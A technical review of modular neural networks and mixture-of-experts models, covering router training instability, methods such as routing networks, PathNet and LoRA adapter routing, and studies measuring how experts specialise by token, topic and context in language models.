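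### Routing networks

A module network starts with modules whose types suit particular steps, such as finding or comparing. Rosenbaum, Klinger and Riemer dropped this requirement in *Routing Networks* (2017). Their modules are ordinary layers with no assigned purpose, and the router learns how to chain them while the modules learn what to compute. In its general form, the procedure is a short loop:

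1. Set the current state h to the input.
2. The router reads h, and the task label if there is one, and picks a module or "stop".
3. If it picks "stop", the network outputs h.
4. Otherwise the network applies the chosen module to h, stores the result as the new h and goes back to step 2.

The 2017 version sets a fixed limit on the number of steps, and the router can pass, which leaves h unchanged for that step.

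After each answer, backpropagation adjusts the modules on the route as if they formed an ordinary network. The router instead gets a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and learns from many such rewards which of its choices helped.

On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, Rosenbaum, Klinger and Riemer treated the 20 broad groups as separate tasks, each of which is to say which of five categories a picture belongs to. Every task had its own router, and all the routers shared the same modules. Since a router can give every picture in its task the same route, three routed layers require only 60 choices in total. The routing network matched the accuracy of cross-stitch networks with 85% less training time. Cross-stitch networks keep a network for each task and learn how to mix their internal signals, so they take longer to train with every added task.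 The routing network saves time by training only the modules on an example's route. A single router for all the tasks did worse and ended up using only one or two modules.

In 2019, Rosenbaum and colleagues investigated the single router's failure. With task labels, value-based methods (those that estimate the value of each module) extended their lead over REINFORCE-type methods and Gumbel-softmax as the number of routed layers grew. To test whether exploration explained the lead, they changed REINFORCE to pick the module that looked best most of the time, and it then behaved more like the value-based methods.

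Without task labels, the router chose modules from the current state alone. A single router that made every choice performed at about chance on CIFAR-100. On a language task with three possible answers, it scored 0% because it kept picking a fourth answer that existed only as a side effect of the code. Giving each layer its own router helped, but only the two value-based methods learned while still using a variety of modules. They ended about 30% below the networks with task labels and also did worse than an ordinary network without routing. Rosenbaum and colleagues did not tune these systems extensively, so better settings might narrow the gap.

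### Why the router and the modules unsettle each other

At the start of training, the modules compute nothing useful and the router picks them more or less at random. The router gets no signal about which module contributed to a correct answer. Each module receives a changing mixture of inputs, and the corrections from different inputs can cancel each other out. Either the router or the modules could learn easily if the other already worked well.

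The loop makes this worse because the router's choices determine its next input. Suppose the router has been choosing between modules 1 and 2 for two steps, which gives four possible sequences and four kinds of resulting state. If an update makes it use module 3 instead of module 2, only the sequence that uses module 1 twice is unchanged. The other three kinds of state are new to the router, and the modules themselves also keep changing during training. The task is hardest for a single router used at every step, since it must handle states from every depth.

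The router's estimates can also become outdated. If one task rarely uses a module that another trains heavily, the module may become good for both, but the first task's router still rarely selects it because its estimate remains low. Advantage learning, one of the two value-based methods, compares each module with the average result from the same state. Rosenbaum and colleagues argue that this can stop a module favoured early in training from gaining a lead that the others can't overcome, since the average rises as that module improves.

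Plain gradient descent consistently worked best for training these networks. Many other training methods use a running record of past gradients, such as momentum, to set the size and direction of the next step. A module that follows module 1 on one example and module 2 on the next can receive very different inputs, so gradients recorded on one route may lead to poor updates on the other.

The simple ±1 reward also did better than a reward based on the network's prediction error, although the error contains more information. Rosenbaum and colleagues suspect that a few badly wrong examples dominate the error-based reward, and that small differences in its value make the router switch modules after small updates.

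Slowing the router's learning helped stabilise early training. Presenting examples in order of difficulty, as Chang and colleagues did in 2019, also helped, but it requires data with a natural order. Task labels were the most reliable remedy, but relying on them conflicts with the aim of having the method discover its own division of labour.

### Remembering good routes

In *Modular Networks*, Kirsch, Kunze and Barber (2018) tried to stabilise training by updating the routes and the modules in separate steps. Their network has several layers, each of which runs K modules from a pool of M, and they store one route for each training example. With six layers, each choosing one of three modules, there are 3⁶ = 729 possible routes, so trying them all is impractical.

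Training alternates between two steps. In the first, the router proposes a few routes for an example, and the program scores each one, and the stored route, by

p(correct answer | route) × p(route | input)

The second factor is the router's probability for the route. Suppose the stored route gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and the router gives the route 0.2, for a score of 0.10. For one proposed route, the answer probability is 0.6 and the route probability is 0.3, for a score of 0.18. For another, they are 0.9 and 0.1, for a score of 0.09. The program replaces the stored route with the first proposal, even though the second predicts the answer better, because the router would be unlikely to choose the second for a new input.

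The second step holds the stored routes fixed while it trains the modules on the examples assigned to them and trains the router to predict the routes, which is an ordinary classification problem. The procedure is a form of the expectation-maximisation that Jordan and Jacobs used, except that each example keeps only its best route instead of being shared among all the experts. Kirsch and colleagues found that preventing collapse required many module updates between changes of route, and that no balancing loss was then needed.

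They tested the method in a small recurrent language model on the Penn Treebank, a collection of 0.9 million words. The table gives the perplexity after 50,000 training steps. In the fixed-modules column, the model uses the same one or three modules for every word.

| Modules run per word | Fixed modules | REINFORCE | Alternating training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 5 | 247.4 | 240.5 | 236.8 |
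| 1 of 15 | 247.4 | 240.8 | 229.7 |
| 3 of 5 | 241.3 | 267.6 | 236.3 |
| 3 of 15 | 241.3 | 274.1 | 246.5 |

Running one well-chosen module out of 15 beat running three fixed ones and used about a third of the module computation. But choosing three of 15 was worse than having no choice, so the method did not handle a larger space of routes well. Noisy top-k routing scored 338 and 423, far worse than no routing. This comparison probably understates how well it can work, since Shazeer and colleagues had made it work in much larger models.

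On CIFAR-10, the modular network fitted the training data better than an ordinary network but was no better on new images, because the router relied on incidental features of the training images. A more constrained router reduced this overfitting considerably.

### Searching for a route for each task

If every input in a task takes the same route, the network does not need a router to choose one for each input. *PathNet* (2017), by Fernando and colleagues, finds the route by evolution. It keeps a population of routes through a large network, trains the modules on them by gradient descent and replaces less successful routes with altered copies of better ones. After the first task, it freezes the modules on the best route and evolves new routes for the next task. The new routes can reuse the frozen modules without changing them. The demonstrations used fairly small networks.

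In *Modular meta-learning* (2018), Alet, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling train a set of small modules on many related tasks. To learn a new task, they keep the module parameters fixed and search only for the structure, meaning which modules to use and how to connect them.

The search uses simulated annealing. It proposes a random change, such as swapping one module for another, and keeps it if the error on the new task's few examples falls. It sometimes keeps a change that raises the error, which helps it escape from structures that no single change can improve. The usual rule keeps such a change with probability exp(−d/T), where d is the increase in error and T is a temperature that falls during the search. If d is 0.1, the probability is 37% at a temperature of 0.1 and under 1% at 0.02.

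Searching over ways to connect a few modules involves far fewer candidates than retraining thousands of parameters. This leaves less room to fit noise, but the right structure has to be among the candidates. The search also needs labelled examples of each new task, whereas a trained router can select modules for a new input immediately.

### Sharing skills between tasks

In *Combining Modular Skills in Multitask Learning*, Ponti, Sordoni and colleagues (2022) use gradient descent to learn which modules, or "skills", each task uses. Each skill is a small set of changes to a base network's parameters, and a table of ones and zeros records which task uses which skill. A task's network is the base plus the average of the task's active skills.

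Suppose one parameter has a base value of 1.0, and three skills change it by +0.4, −0.2 and +0.6.

| Task | Skill 1 | Skill 2 | Skill 3 | Average change | Resulting parameter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.50 | 1.50 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.80 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.27 | 1.27 |

Each layer has its own table, so a task can combine different skills at different depths. Familiar designs are special cases, since a table with one skill per task gives each task separate parameters, and a table with a single column of ones makes all tasks share the same parameters.

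Each entry has its own on-off probability instead of a share of a softmax, so a complex task can use more skills than a simple one. To pass gradients through the choice, Ponti and colleagues use a two-option version of Gumbel-softmax. If an entry's probability is q and u is a random number between 0 and 1, its value in training is

r / (1 + r), where r = q u / ((1 − q)(1 − u))

With q = 0.8, drawing u = 0.5 gives 0.8, u = 0.9 gives 0.97, and u = 0.1 gives 0.31. Training therefore blends the skills to some degree, as SMEAR does, although the table is meant to end up with definite entries.

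The main risk is that every entry drifts towards 1. Every task in the example would then have the parameter 1.27, and the skills would never become distinct. Ponti and colleagues counter this either by using a statistical prior that favours varied subsets of skills or by making the table learn faster than the skills. Rosenbaum and colleagues recommended the opposite of the second remedy, slowing the router early in training. The settings differ, however, because the table here has one row per task and does not depend on the network's changing internal states.

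Ponti and colleagues tested the method on BabyAI, a simulated grid world where an agent follows written instructions, using eight levels that need different combinations of skills. The agent reached near-perfect success in significantly fewer practice episodes than agents with fully shared or fully separate parameters. It also beat an agent whose table came from the skills that BabyAI's designers had used to build each level. As with SMEAR and the learned layouts on CLEVR, a division that looked right to people was not the best one for training. On CrossFit, a collection of 160 language tasks, the method adapted to new tasks from a few examples better than several alternatives, including HyperFormer, which generates parameters for each task.

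### Routing among finished adapters

By 2023, according to Ruder and colleagues, the most common way to use modules with leading models was to add them to a trained network that stayed frozen. Work on routing among LoRA adapters follows this pattern and avoids much of the instability of routing networks, because the modules no longer change while the router learns.

Some methods combine adapters without a router. According to Molavi and colleagues, LoRAHub learns fixed weights for merging several adapters, and LoRA-LEGO takes adapters apart and rebuilds them into one. Every input then goes through the same merged adapter, so these methods cannot switch between adapters within a text.

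Molavi and colleagues' own system keeps the adapters separate. They trained one adapter for each of five kinds of question: school maths, science, medicine, reading comprehension and grammar. They then froze all five and trained a small adapter for the attention layers and a small router, shared across layers, that picks exactly one of the five adapters for each token. This second stage used at most 1,000 examples per data set. The table shows average accuracy over the five data sets for Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

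| How the system uses the adapters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One fixed merge (LoRAHub) | 67.8% | 75.8% |
| Top-1, scaled by routing weight, adapters retrained | 65.7% | 77.7% |
| Top-2 blend, adapters retrained | 70.8% | 78.3% |
| Top-1 at full strength, adapters frozen | 72.1% | 79.8% |
| Separate classifier picks one adapter per prompt | 72.8% | 79.9% |

Full-strength hard selection beat the blends and trained far fewer parameters. On the smaller model, it trained about 73 million, compared with 606 million for the scaled top-1 method. Molavi and colleagues argue that blending adds little because the top-2 router gives one adapter 71% of the weight on average. But the other adapter still gets 29%, so the blend is not close to a single choice.

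The classifier in the last row selects one adapter for the whole prompt, rather than routing inside the network. It identified the prompt's subject correctly 99.7% of the time, and this method did slightly better than choosing adapters token by token. A predicted task label is enough when each prompt belongs to one known subject.

Token routing scored 3.3 points higher on average when a prompt mixed subjects. Molavi and colleagues put a maths problem and a reading question into each prompt, without training any system on such mixtures. The classifier, which had to choose one adapter for both questions, scored 61.6% on the maths and 63.9% on the reading. The token router scored 59.0% and 73.0%. Some of the difference may come from the extra attention adapter instead of the routing, since the comparison changed both.

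## Specialisation in controlled experiments

Modules are specialised when different kinds of input go to different modules. To measure this, researchers have to know what the kinds are, but there is no agreed list for photographs or ordinary text. They therefore generate artificial data from rules they write themselves.

### Measuring specialisation

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, give a network as many modules as there are rules and make every rule equally common. They then record an activation matrix of each module's average routing weight on inputs from each rule. The table shows a made-up example with four rules.

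| | Module 1 | Module 2 | Module 3 | Module 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule C | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Rule D | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.225 | 0.275 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

One measure of collapse needs only the average weight of the least-used module, p, and the number of rules, R:

collapse = 1 − R × p

The measure here is 1 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.8. It is 0 when all modules are used equally and 1 when some module is never used. A companion measure accounts for the underuse of every module.

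Alignment measures how far the matrix is from perfect specialisation, in which each rule has its own module. It is calculated from the one-to-one pairing of rules and modules with the highest average weight. Here, that pairing matches rule A with module 1, B with 2, C with 4 and D with 3, with weights of 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The distance is one minus the average weight, or 0.325 on a scale from 0 to 1.

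Inverse mutual information is 1 − I / log R, where I is how much knowing the rule reduces uncertainty about the module. A fourth measure, adaptation, shows whether the modules' loads change to match when the rules become more or less common. Lower is better on all of them.

| Router | Collapse | Alignment | Inverse mutual information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| The example above | 0.8 | 0.325 | 0.40 |
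| Oracle (one module per rule) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Random routing balances the load perfectly but has the worst possible specialisation scores. The router in the example is much more specialised, but its load is badly unbalanced.

### Learned routers against an oracle

In the simplest of Mittal and colleagues' tasks, each example consists of two random numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a label for the rule c. The answer is

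y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂

If rule 1 has coefficients 2 and −1 and rule 2 has 0.5 and 3, the inputs 1 and 2 give 0 under rule 1 and 6.5 under rule 2. In two other versions, suited to attention and recurrent networks, the rule can change from one token to the next. In some tasks the network predicts the result itself, and in others it predicts only the sign.

They compared four kinds of network with roughly equal numbers of parameters:

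- a monolithic network, which takes the numbers and the rule label together
- a modular network with soft selection, in which each module computes an answer and a score from the whole input
- a modular network whose routing weights depend only on the rule label
- a modular network with oracle routing, in which the label directly selects the module

With enough parameters, the monolithic network can compute anything the others can, and each modular design can represent everything that more restricted ones can. The advantage of oracle routing must therefore come from easier training or better use of limited parameters, rather than from greater expressiveness.

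Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models, varying the number of rules from 2 to 32, the size of the network, the coefficients and the random starting point. Networks with oracle routing performed best most often and learned faster. The learned modular networks generally outperformed the monolithic ones, but often by a small margin, and with only a few rules the monolithic networks were as good or sometimes better. As the number of rules grew, learned routing fell further behind oracle routing.

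Collapse and specialisation also got worse with more rules. Part of the change in alignment comes from the measure itself, since a random router scores 0.5 with two rules and 0.97 with 32. Inverse mutual information does not drift in this way, and Mittal and colleagues report the same trend on that measure.

The router that used only the rule label needed to learn no more than a lookup table with one entry per rule. It collapsed less than the ordinary modular network but was only marginally more specialised, and it remained far from the oracle. Distracting information in the input therefore explains only part of the failure. The rest probably comes from training the router and the modules together, where an early lead for one module tends to grow.

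The ranking was similar on shifted data. Mittal and colleagues increased the spread of the input numbers and, for the attention and recurrent networks, changed the length of the sequences. They trained the attention models on sequences of 10 tokens and tested them on sequences of 3 to 30. Perfect specialisation again helped, especially with many rules. But the shifts were mild, and the results often closely followed those on ordinary data. None of the tests held back particular combinations of rules, so they provide little evidence about compositional generalisation.

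The set-up favours modules in that the data come from linear rules without noise and the network has exactly one module per rule. Other choices disadvantage them. Every training step used fresh examples, so the experiment could not show whether modules help when data are scarce. Mittal and colleagues also used generic training settings and left balancing losses and hard selection for later work. A soft router with plain training fell well short of the oracle, but a carefully tuned hard router might do better.

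### Reuse in networks without a router

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) looked for specialised parts in ordinary networks. They trained a network, froze it and then learned an on-off switch for every weight, using a straight-through form of Gumbel-softmax and a penalty that pushed the switches towards "off". When they trained the switches on a single subtask, the weights that stayed on were those the network needed for that subtask.

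One study tested whether networks use different weights for different functions, and whether they reuse the same weights when a task calls for one function twice. For the first question, a network added or multiplied two-digit numbers and gave the last two digits of the result. The two operations shared many weights near the input and output but fewer in the middle layers.

To test reuse, Csordás and colleagues had a feed-forward network and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, each compute a + b and c + d, with separate input and output units for each sum. The numbers came from the same range, so one adder would have been enough for both. In each network, they found the weights needed for a + b, then tested the network with only those weights and with only the others.

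| Weights kept | Feed-forward, a + b | Feed-forward, c + d | LSTM, a + b | LSTM, c + d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Those needed for a + b | 100% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| All the others | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 1%. Removing the weights used for one sum left the other almost intact, so the networks had learned addition twice. Whether two operations shared weights depended more on whether they used the same input and output units than on whether they were the same operation.

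Béna and Goodman (2021) point out in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* that learning on/off switches for weights can uncover a working part even in an untrained network. The second row of the table is therefore stronger evidence than the first, because it shows what the network loses without those weights.

Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard because an ordinary network moves data to the shared part with the same kind of weights it uses to transform data, and so changes the data on the way. Routing networks are designed to separate moving data from transforming it.

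The same pattern appeared in larger tasks. One network learned to translate commands such as "jump twice" into actions. The researchers then trained the switches on commands that included "jump" only on its own. This turned off almost half of the final-layer weights for the jump action, and the network did much worse on the combinations left out. It had apparently used separate weights for particular combinations instead of one general rule. Image classifiers also had weights that only one category needed. Without the weights for aeroplanes, a network tended to label aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also often appear against blue backgrounds.

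### What makes modules specialise

Béna and Goodman tested whether separate wiring leads to separate functions. Their network has two recurrent modules, each receiving an image of one handwritten digit. The network must return one of the two digits, depending on whether they have the same parity. Each module can recognise its own digit and needs only one bit of information from the other, so the task suits a division of labour.

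They varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that exist. A standard measure of structural modularity, Q, is then

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

Q runs from 0 with all the connections to 0.5 with none, and is already 0.41 with 10% of them. But on two of the three measures of specialisation, the modules began to specialise only when Q was above 0.49, which means under 1% of the connections.

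In a later study, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) varied the task and the design. Specialisation was stronger with few connections or small modules, and weaker when the two digits were often the same. If both modules received both images, they specialised mainly when each was too small to recognise both digits. Specialisation also changed while the network processed a single example: with many connections, it dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate.

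Spare capacity seems to encourage duplication. Béna and Goodman's larger modules could each learn both digits, and Csordás and colleagues' networks had room for two adders. When Csordás and colleagues trained one network on a series of image tasks, it shared few weights between tasks until no free weights were left.

*On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) derives exact equations for how simple linear networks learn. In its data, each object has features such as size, shape and colour, plus a marker unique to that object. Three two-valued features give eight objects. A module that uses only the features can learn its part of the task from three suitable examples, and four random ones are enough 91% of the time. A network that also learns from the unique markers needs all eight.

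An undivided network provably always mixes the general rule with the markers unique to each example. Separating the outputs alone does not prevent this. A module learns the general rule only if the architecture keeps these markers away from it completely. In a test with images of three-digit numbers, a network predicted each digit separately and also classified the whole number into one of 1,000 categories. The digit predictions generalised well only when they had their own layers. The researchers chose this split themselves, so the experiment shows that the right division helps but does not show that training can find it.

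*Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* proves that, under some conditions, gradient descent can lead a mixture of experts to discover hidden clusters in a regression problem. Each cluster follows a simple function that an expert can begin to learn by itself. An ordinary network fails to detect the clusters because it can process the problem only as a whole.

The order of the data can also help modules specialise. Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, trained a network on two tasks in alternating blocks, without indicating which task was current. The network's output is a weighted sum of two modules. The weights in this sum do not depend on the input, so there is no router in the usual sense. Gradient descent adjusts them throughout training and updates them faster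 than the modules, while a penalty pushes them to be positive and sum to one.

At first, both modules relearned the current task after every switch. Later, each module settled on one task, and only the weights on the modules had to change at a switch. Specialisation reinforces itself, because the weights move faster when the modules differ, and a module with a low weight changes less during training on the other task. A version with equal learning speeds and no penalty kept overwriting what it had learned. For the same total training time, longer blocks produced more specialisation. Mittal and colleagues drew a rule at random for every example, which may have made specialisation harder, though neither study tested this.

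The router's starting values also affect specialisation. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, trained small mixtures of experts to compress and reconstruct inputs made of 100 independent features. They call an expert specialised if it represents some features cleanly, without overlap with others, and receives the inputs that contain them. With ordinary random starting values, 461 of 1,000 experts represented no feature cleanly. When the router began by assigning each expert its own group of features, the number fell to 335. In both cases, experts with one or two clean features handled about 10% of inputs, an even share among ten experts, so an expert's load was a poor indicator of what it had learned.

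An added training objective can make modules specialise without a learned router. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, divided a layer of an image classifier into four modules and ran only the one with the strongest activity. One term favours a clear winner for each image, and another favours even use of the modules across images. The mutual information between an image's category and its module rose from 0.036 in an ordinary network to 0.649, where the maximum is 1.386. Accuracy fell from 58.8% to 57.8%.

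Removing modules gave a less clear result. Taking out one module lowered accuracy by 22.4 points on the categories it mainly handled and by 11.4 on the rest, a gap of 11.0. Removing equal slices of the ordinary network gave a gap of 10.6. The gap was clearly larger than in the ordinary network only in the next layer, at 18.2 points against 6.8. In another test, all the modules ran during training and only the strongest one ran afterwards. The strongest module still tended to differ between categories, but the modules did not work reliably alone. So specialised routing does not guarantee that the modules have separate functions.

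Experts may also learn to divide inputs in ways that do not match human categories. In *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2025), experts trained on unlabelled drawings divided them by appearance, and some drawings of cats that resembled faces went to the expert for faces. A measure based on category labels would give this division a low score for specialisation.

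Dividing a network into modules therefore does not reliably make them specialise. Specialisation sometimes emerges from training alone, but most of the clearly specialised networks in these experiments had something that encouraged it, such as a split chosen by the designers, limited connections or an extra term in the objective.

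## Specialisation in large language models

Researchers have no known rules to check the experts in a trained language model against, so they record which experts run on which tokens and look for patterns. The patterns they find depend heavily on whether they group the tokens by topic, word or the model's internal state.

### Topics and words

Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, looked for experts that specialised by topic. They ran Mixtral 8x7B on text from the Pile, a large collection sorted by source, and counted how often each of the eight experts ran in the first, a middle and the last layer. The counts were almost the same for scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy articles, and differed slightly only for a set of computer-generated maths problems.

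The patterns that did appear had more to do with syntax and layout. The word "self" in Python code often went to the same expert, and so did indentation in code. Neighbouring tokens also tended to share experts. In the middle layer, the top-scoring expert stayed the same from one token to the next 24% to 28% of the time, against 12.5% by chance.

*OpenMoE* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) traced the routing to individual tokens. Its models had 32 experts in each routed layer and ran two per token. Text from different sources and code in different programming languages spread almost evenly over the experts. Routing differed more between human languages, with simplified and traditional Chinese going mainly to the same two experts and Japanese and Korean sharing another.

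Experts specialised most clearly, by far, by token. The word ending "ed" went to the same few experts in every sentence. One expert's most frequent tokens included "can", "will" and "would", and another's included "have", "has" and "had". One expert ran often on code and maths because it handled "=", "and" and line breaks, which are common in both. Xue and colleagues call this context-independent specialisation. It resembles the lookup table that Roller and colleagues used in place of a router, except that training produced the table.

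The assignments settled early. Copies of the model saved 200 billion tokens apart routed the same tokens in almost the same way, even though the researchers had since cut the share of code in the training data from about half to a fifth and changed the training objective. *OLMoE* also reports that routes form early in training and that later fine-tuning barely affects them.

OpenMoE's router settled on its routes early in training and learned to balance the load across experts on the original training data. Each expert had a limited capacity, so when some filled up on conversations and multilingual text, the model dropped many of the tokens that came later in the text. Fine-tuning on conversations did not help.

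Xue and colleagues found the same token patterns in DeepSeek-MoE but not in Mixtral. They think this is because Mistral probably made Mixtral by copying the feed-forward blocks of a finished dense model, which would have left the experts much alike. Mistral has not described the process in detail, so this is a guess.

Later models show more division by topic. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) write in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that the reports on OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3 both found that text from different domains activates markedly different sets of experts. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also tests specialisation by removing the top experts, on the reasoning that a model with redundant experts should lose less performance.

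The balancing method may explain some of the difference between models. *OLMoE* suggests that a balancing loss could keep experts from specialising in a domain, because it pushes the model to use them all about equally. But without the loss, the first layer of a test version collapsed onto two experts.

### Similar internal states, similar experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick start from the arithmetic of the router. By the time a token reaches a mixture-of-experts layer, the model represents it as a list of numbers, h, called its hidden state. The router multiplies h by a matrix P, which has one row per expert, and the result Ph is the list of scores. For any two tokens i and j,

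‖Phᵢ − Phⱼ‖ ≤ ‖PΠ‖ × ‖Π(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖ + ‖P(I − Π)(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖

The double bars denote the length of a list of numbers or, for a matrix, the largest factor by which it can stretch one. Π keeps the directions in which the hidden states vary most, and I − Π keeps the rest. If nearly all the variation lies in the directions Π keeps, the last term is close to zero. The two tokens' scores can then differ by at most about the distance between their hidden states times the router's largest stretch factor. Similar hidden states therefore give similar scores and, except near a tie, the same experts.

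Hidden states can be far apart and still have identical router scores. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, expert 1's score is the first number, and expert 2's score is minus the first number. The states (1, 0) and (1, 5) then have the same scores, because neither score depends on the second number.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick checked this on pairs of tokens from 16 web texts in five models. Tokens with similar states always had similar scores, but tokens with different states sometimes did too, so the plots form a triangle. The paper's abstract calls similar states "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use, but the plots show only that they are sufficient. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the actual differences in scores fell far below the bound.

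Every linear function has this property, so the bound alone tells us little about trained routers. It does make the router's inputs a place to look for specialisation, because code and poetry can use different experts only if the model already represents them differently. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick compared 100 general web texts with 100 mathematical ones and found that texts with more similar average states used more similar experts. Pairs from different collections were less alike than pairs from the same one, which would account for the domain patterns in OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3.

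### Whether context matters

A token's hidden state depends on the token and, through the attention layers, on the text before it. So if routes follow hidden states, they should depend on context, especially in later layers. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick put the word "apple" into an everyday text and a text about code, and recorded which experts GPT-OSS-20B routed it to. The experts mostly matched in the first layer but less so in later layers. A six-token sentence placed in everyday and medical contexts showed the same pattern.

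This contradicts OpenMoE's finding, which the three researchers attribute to insufficient training. They did not test that explanation, and OpenMoE's own data are evidence against it, because its routing hardly changed over several hundred billion tokens of further training.

*Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) offers another explanation, that OpenMoE did not separate the layers, although Xue and colleagues did compare layers and saw no significant differences. The 2026 study had a model write many programs from the same opening text and compared the experts that ran on different tokens. Any overlap beyond chance must come from something other than the token itself, such as the shared context. The overlap was about 0.09 in the first layer and 0.223 in a middle layer, 14 times the chance level. In this model, token identity therefore matters most near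 the input and context matters more in the middle, but OpenMoE may simply be different.

### Balancing and the shared direction

The hidden states of different tokens often have a large part in common. Write each state as h = μ + ξ, where μ is the shared part and ξ is what distinguishes the token. If μ adds 3 to expert 1's score and nothing to the others, most tokens go to expert 1 whatever their ξ. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove that a router trained to balance the load ends up with

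Pμ ≈ c × (1, 1, …, 1)

for some number c. The shared part then adds the same amount to every score, which changes neither the softmax weights nor the top-k choice, and only ξ affects the route. The proof assumes small scores and a router trained for balance alone, so a real router should show a weaker version of the effect.

In GPT-OSS-20B, which used a balancing loss, hidden states within a text became more alike with depth. After layer 11 the router's scores did not, and the router responded only weakly to the direction the hidden states shared. Trinity Mini and Moonlight, which were balanced by the bias method, did not show this weak response. But they also used a different training algorithm, so the balancing method may not explain the difference.

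The result may also explain why balancing over small batches hurt specialisation in Qiu and colleagues' tests. A small batch holds few texts, so what its tokens have in common is partly their topic. A router that learns to ignore what the tokens share therefore learns to ignore topics, and what it must ignore changes from batch to batch. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest this explanation but did not train models to test it.

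Training also aligns the router with the directions in which ordinary text varies. Shuffling or reversing the tokens of 16 web texts lowered the largest routing weight on average, which means the router was less decisive. But scrambled text is an extreme example of unfamiliar data.

### The 60% overlap

Even if experts differ by domain, it may not be possible to predict which ones a particular problem will use. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick took solutions to 30 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, written by 60 language models, and ran them through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that handled 80% of the routing. The overlap between two sets is the number of experts they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. For example, two sets of eight experts with six in common have an overlap of 6 ÷ 10, or 60%.

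The routes for two solutions to the same problem overlapped by about 60% when different models wrote them. The overlap was about the same for one model's solutions to different problems, and far higher for its repeated solutions to the same problem. The writing model's style apparently affects the routes as much as the problem does.

All the texts were competition maths, so the test does not show whether maths and law, for instance, use different experts. It also did not measure the overlap between different writers on different problems. Without that baseline, the 60% figure does not show how much a shared problem contributes to the overlap.

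A model can also use different experts to read a prompt than to write its answer. In its last layers, GPT-OSS-20B used almost exactly the same experts to read a hard exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers raised its prediction error on prompts by less than 10%. Once the model began its answers, it used different experts for different texts, and the missing experts mattered a great deal. The researchers suspect that the last layers were preparing the standard opening that GPT-OSS-20B gives all its answers. A model without such an opening did not show a comparable overlap in the experts it used to read different prompts. Studies that record routes only on short prompts may therefore miss much of the specialisation.

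### Many small specialities per expert

An expert whose inputs fit no single topic might still specialise in several narrower ones. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (*RouterInterp*, 2026) call this superposed specialisation. A model has to handle far more kinds of input than it has experts, so each expert has to take several kinds, and on this view those kinds need not be related.

Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to study what each expert responds to. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that represents a hidden state using a few features from a list of many thousands, each of which ideally corresponds to one recognisable pattern. They trained simple classifiers to predict from the active features whether each expert would run, and compared the results with predictions from the words alone. They scored the predictions with F1, which combines the share of predicted runs that were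 right with the share of actual runs that the classifier caught, and has a maximum of 1.

| Information used to predict the route | OLMoE, layer 11 | GPT-OSS-20B, layer 12 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current token | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Current and previous tokens | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.74 | 0.73 |

The token alone predicts much of OLMoE's routing but little of GPT-OSS-20B's, which is further evidence that models differ in how much their routing depends on the token. The features predicted routing well in both models, but not always better than simpler measures of the hidden state. In layer 16 of GPT-OSS-20B, a classifier that used the most active neurons did better.

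Lasy and colleagues then took the 20 features that best predicted each expert, had a language model describe each one, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. The 20 features of an expert with a single topic would all fall into one group, while 20 random features would fall into about 16.6 groups. The experts' features fell into an average of 10.8 groups in a late layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in a late layer of GPT-OSS-20B. One expert was used for both instructions for the C compiler and "spices and herbs", and another for both medical conditions and electronic components.

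These figures are evidence against each expert covering a single topic, but requiring all 20 features to fall into one of 50 groups is a strict test, because a topic such as medicine could easily span several groups. The averages are also about a third of the way from the value expected at random to the value for a single group, so the experts have some coherence.

The researchers also repeated Mixtral's test on GPT-OSS-20B, using about 10 million tokens from 16 sources in the Pile. For each expert, they divided the share of its tokens that came from a given source by that source's share of all the text. Most ratios were close to 1, although a few experts ran unusually often on code or scientific papers.

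They give two possible reasons for the mixture but test neither directly. Kinds of text that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering much, and balancing the load over small batches spreads the tokens of one topic across experts. The mixture is compatible with findings that particular experts matter for one language, or for refusing harmful requests, because an expert can be important for Spanish and still process mostly other text.

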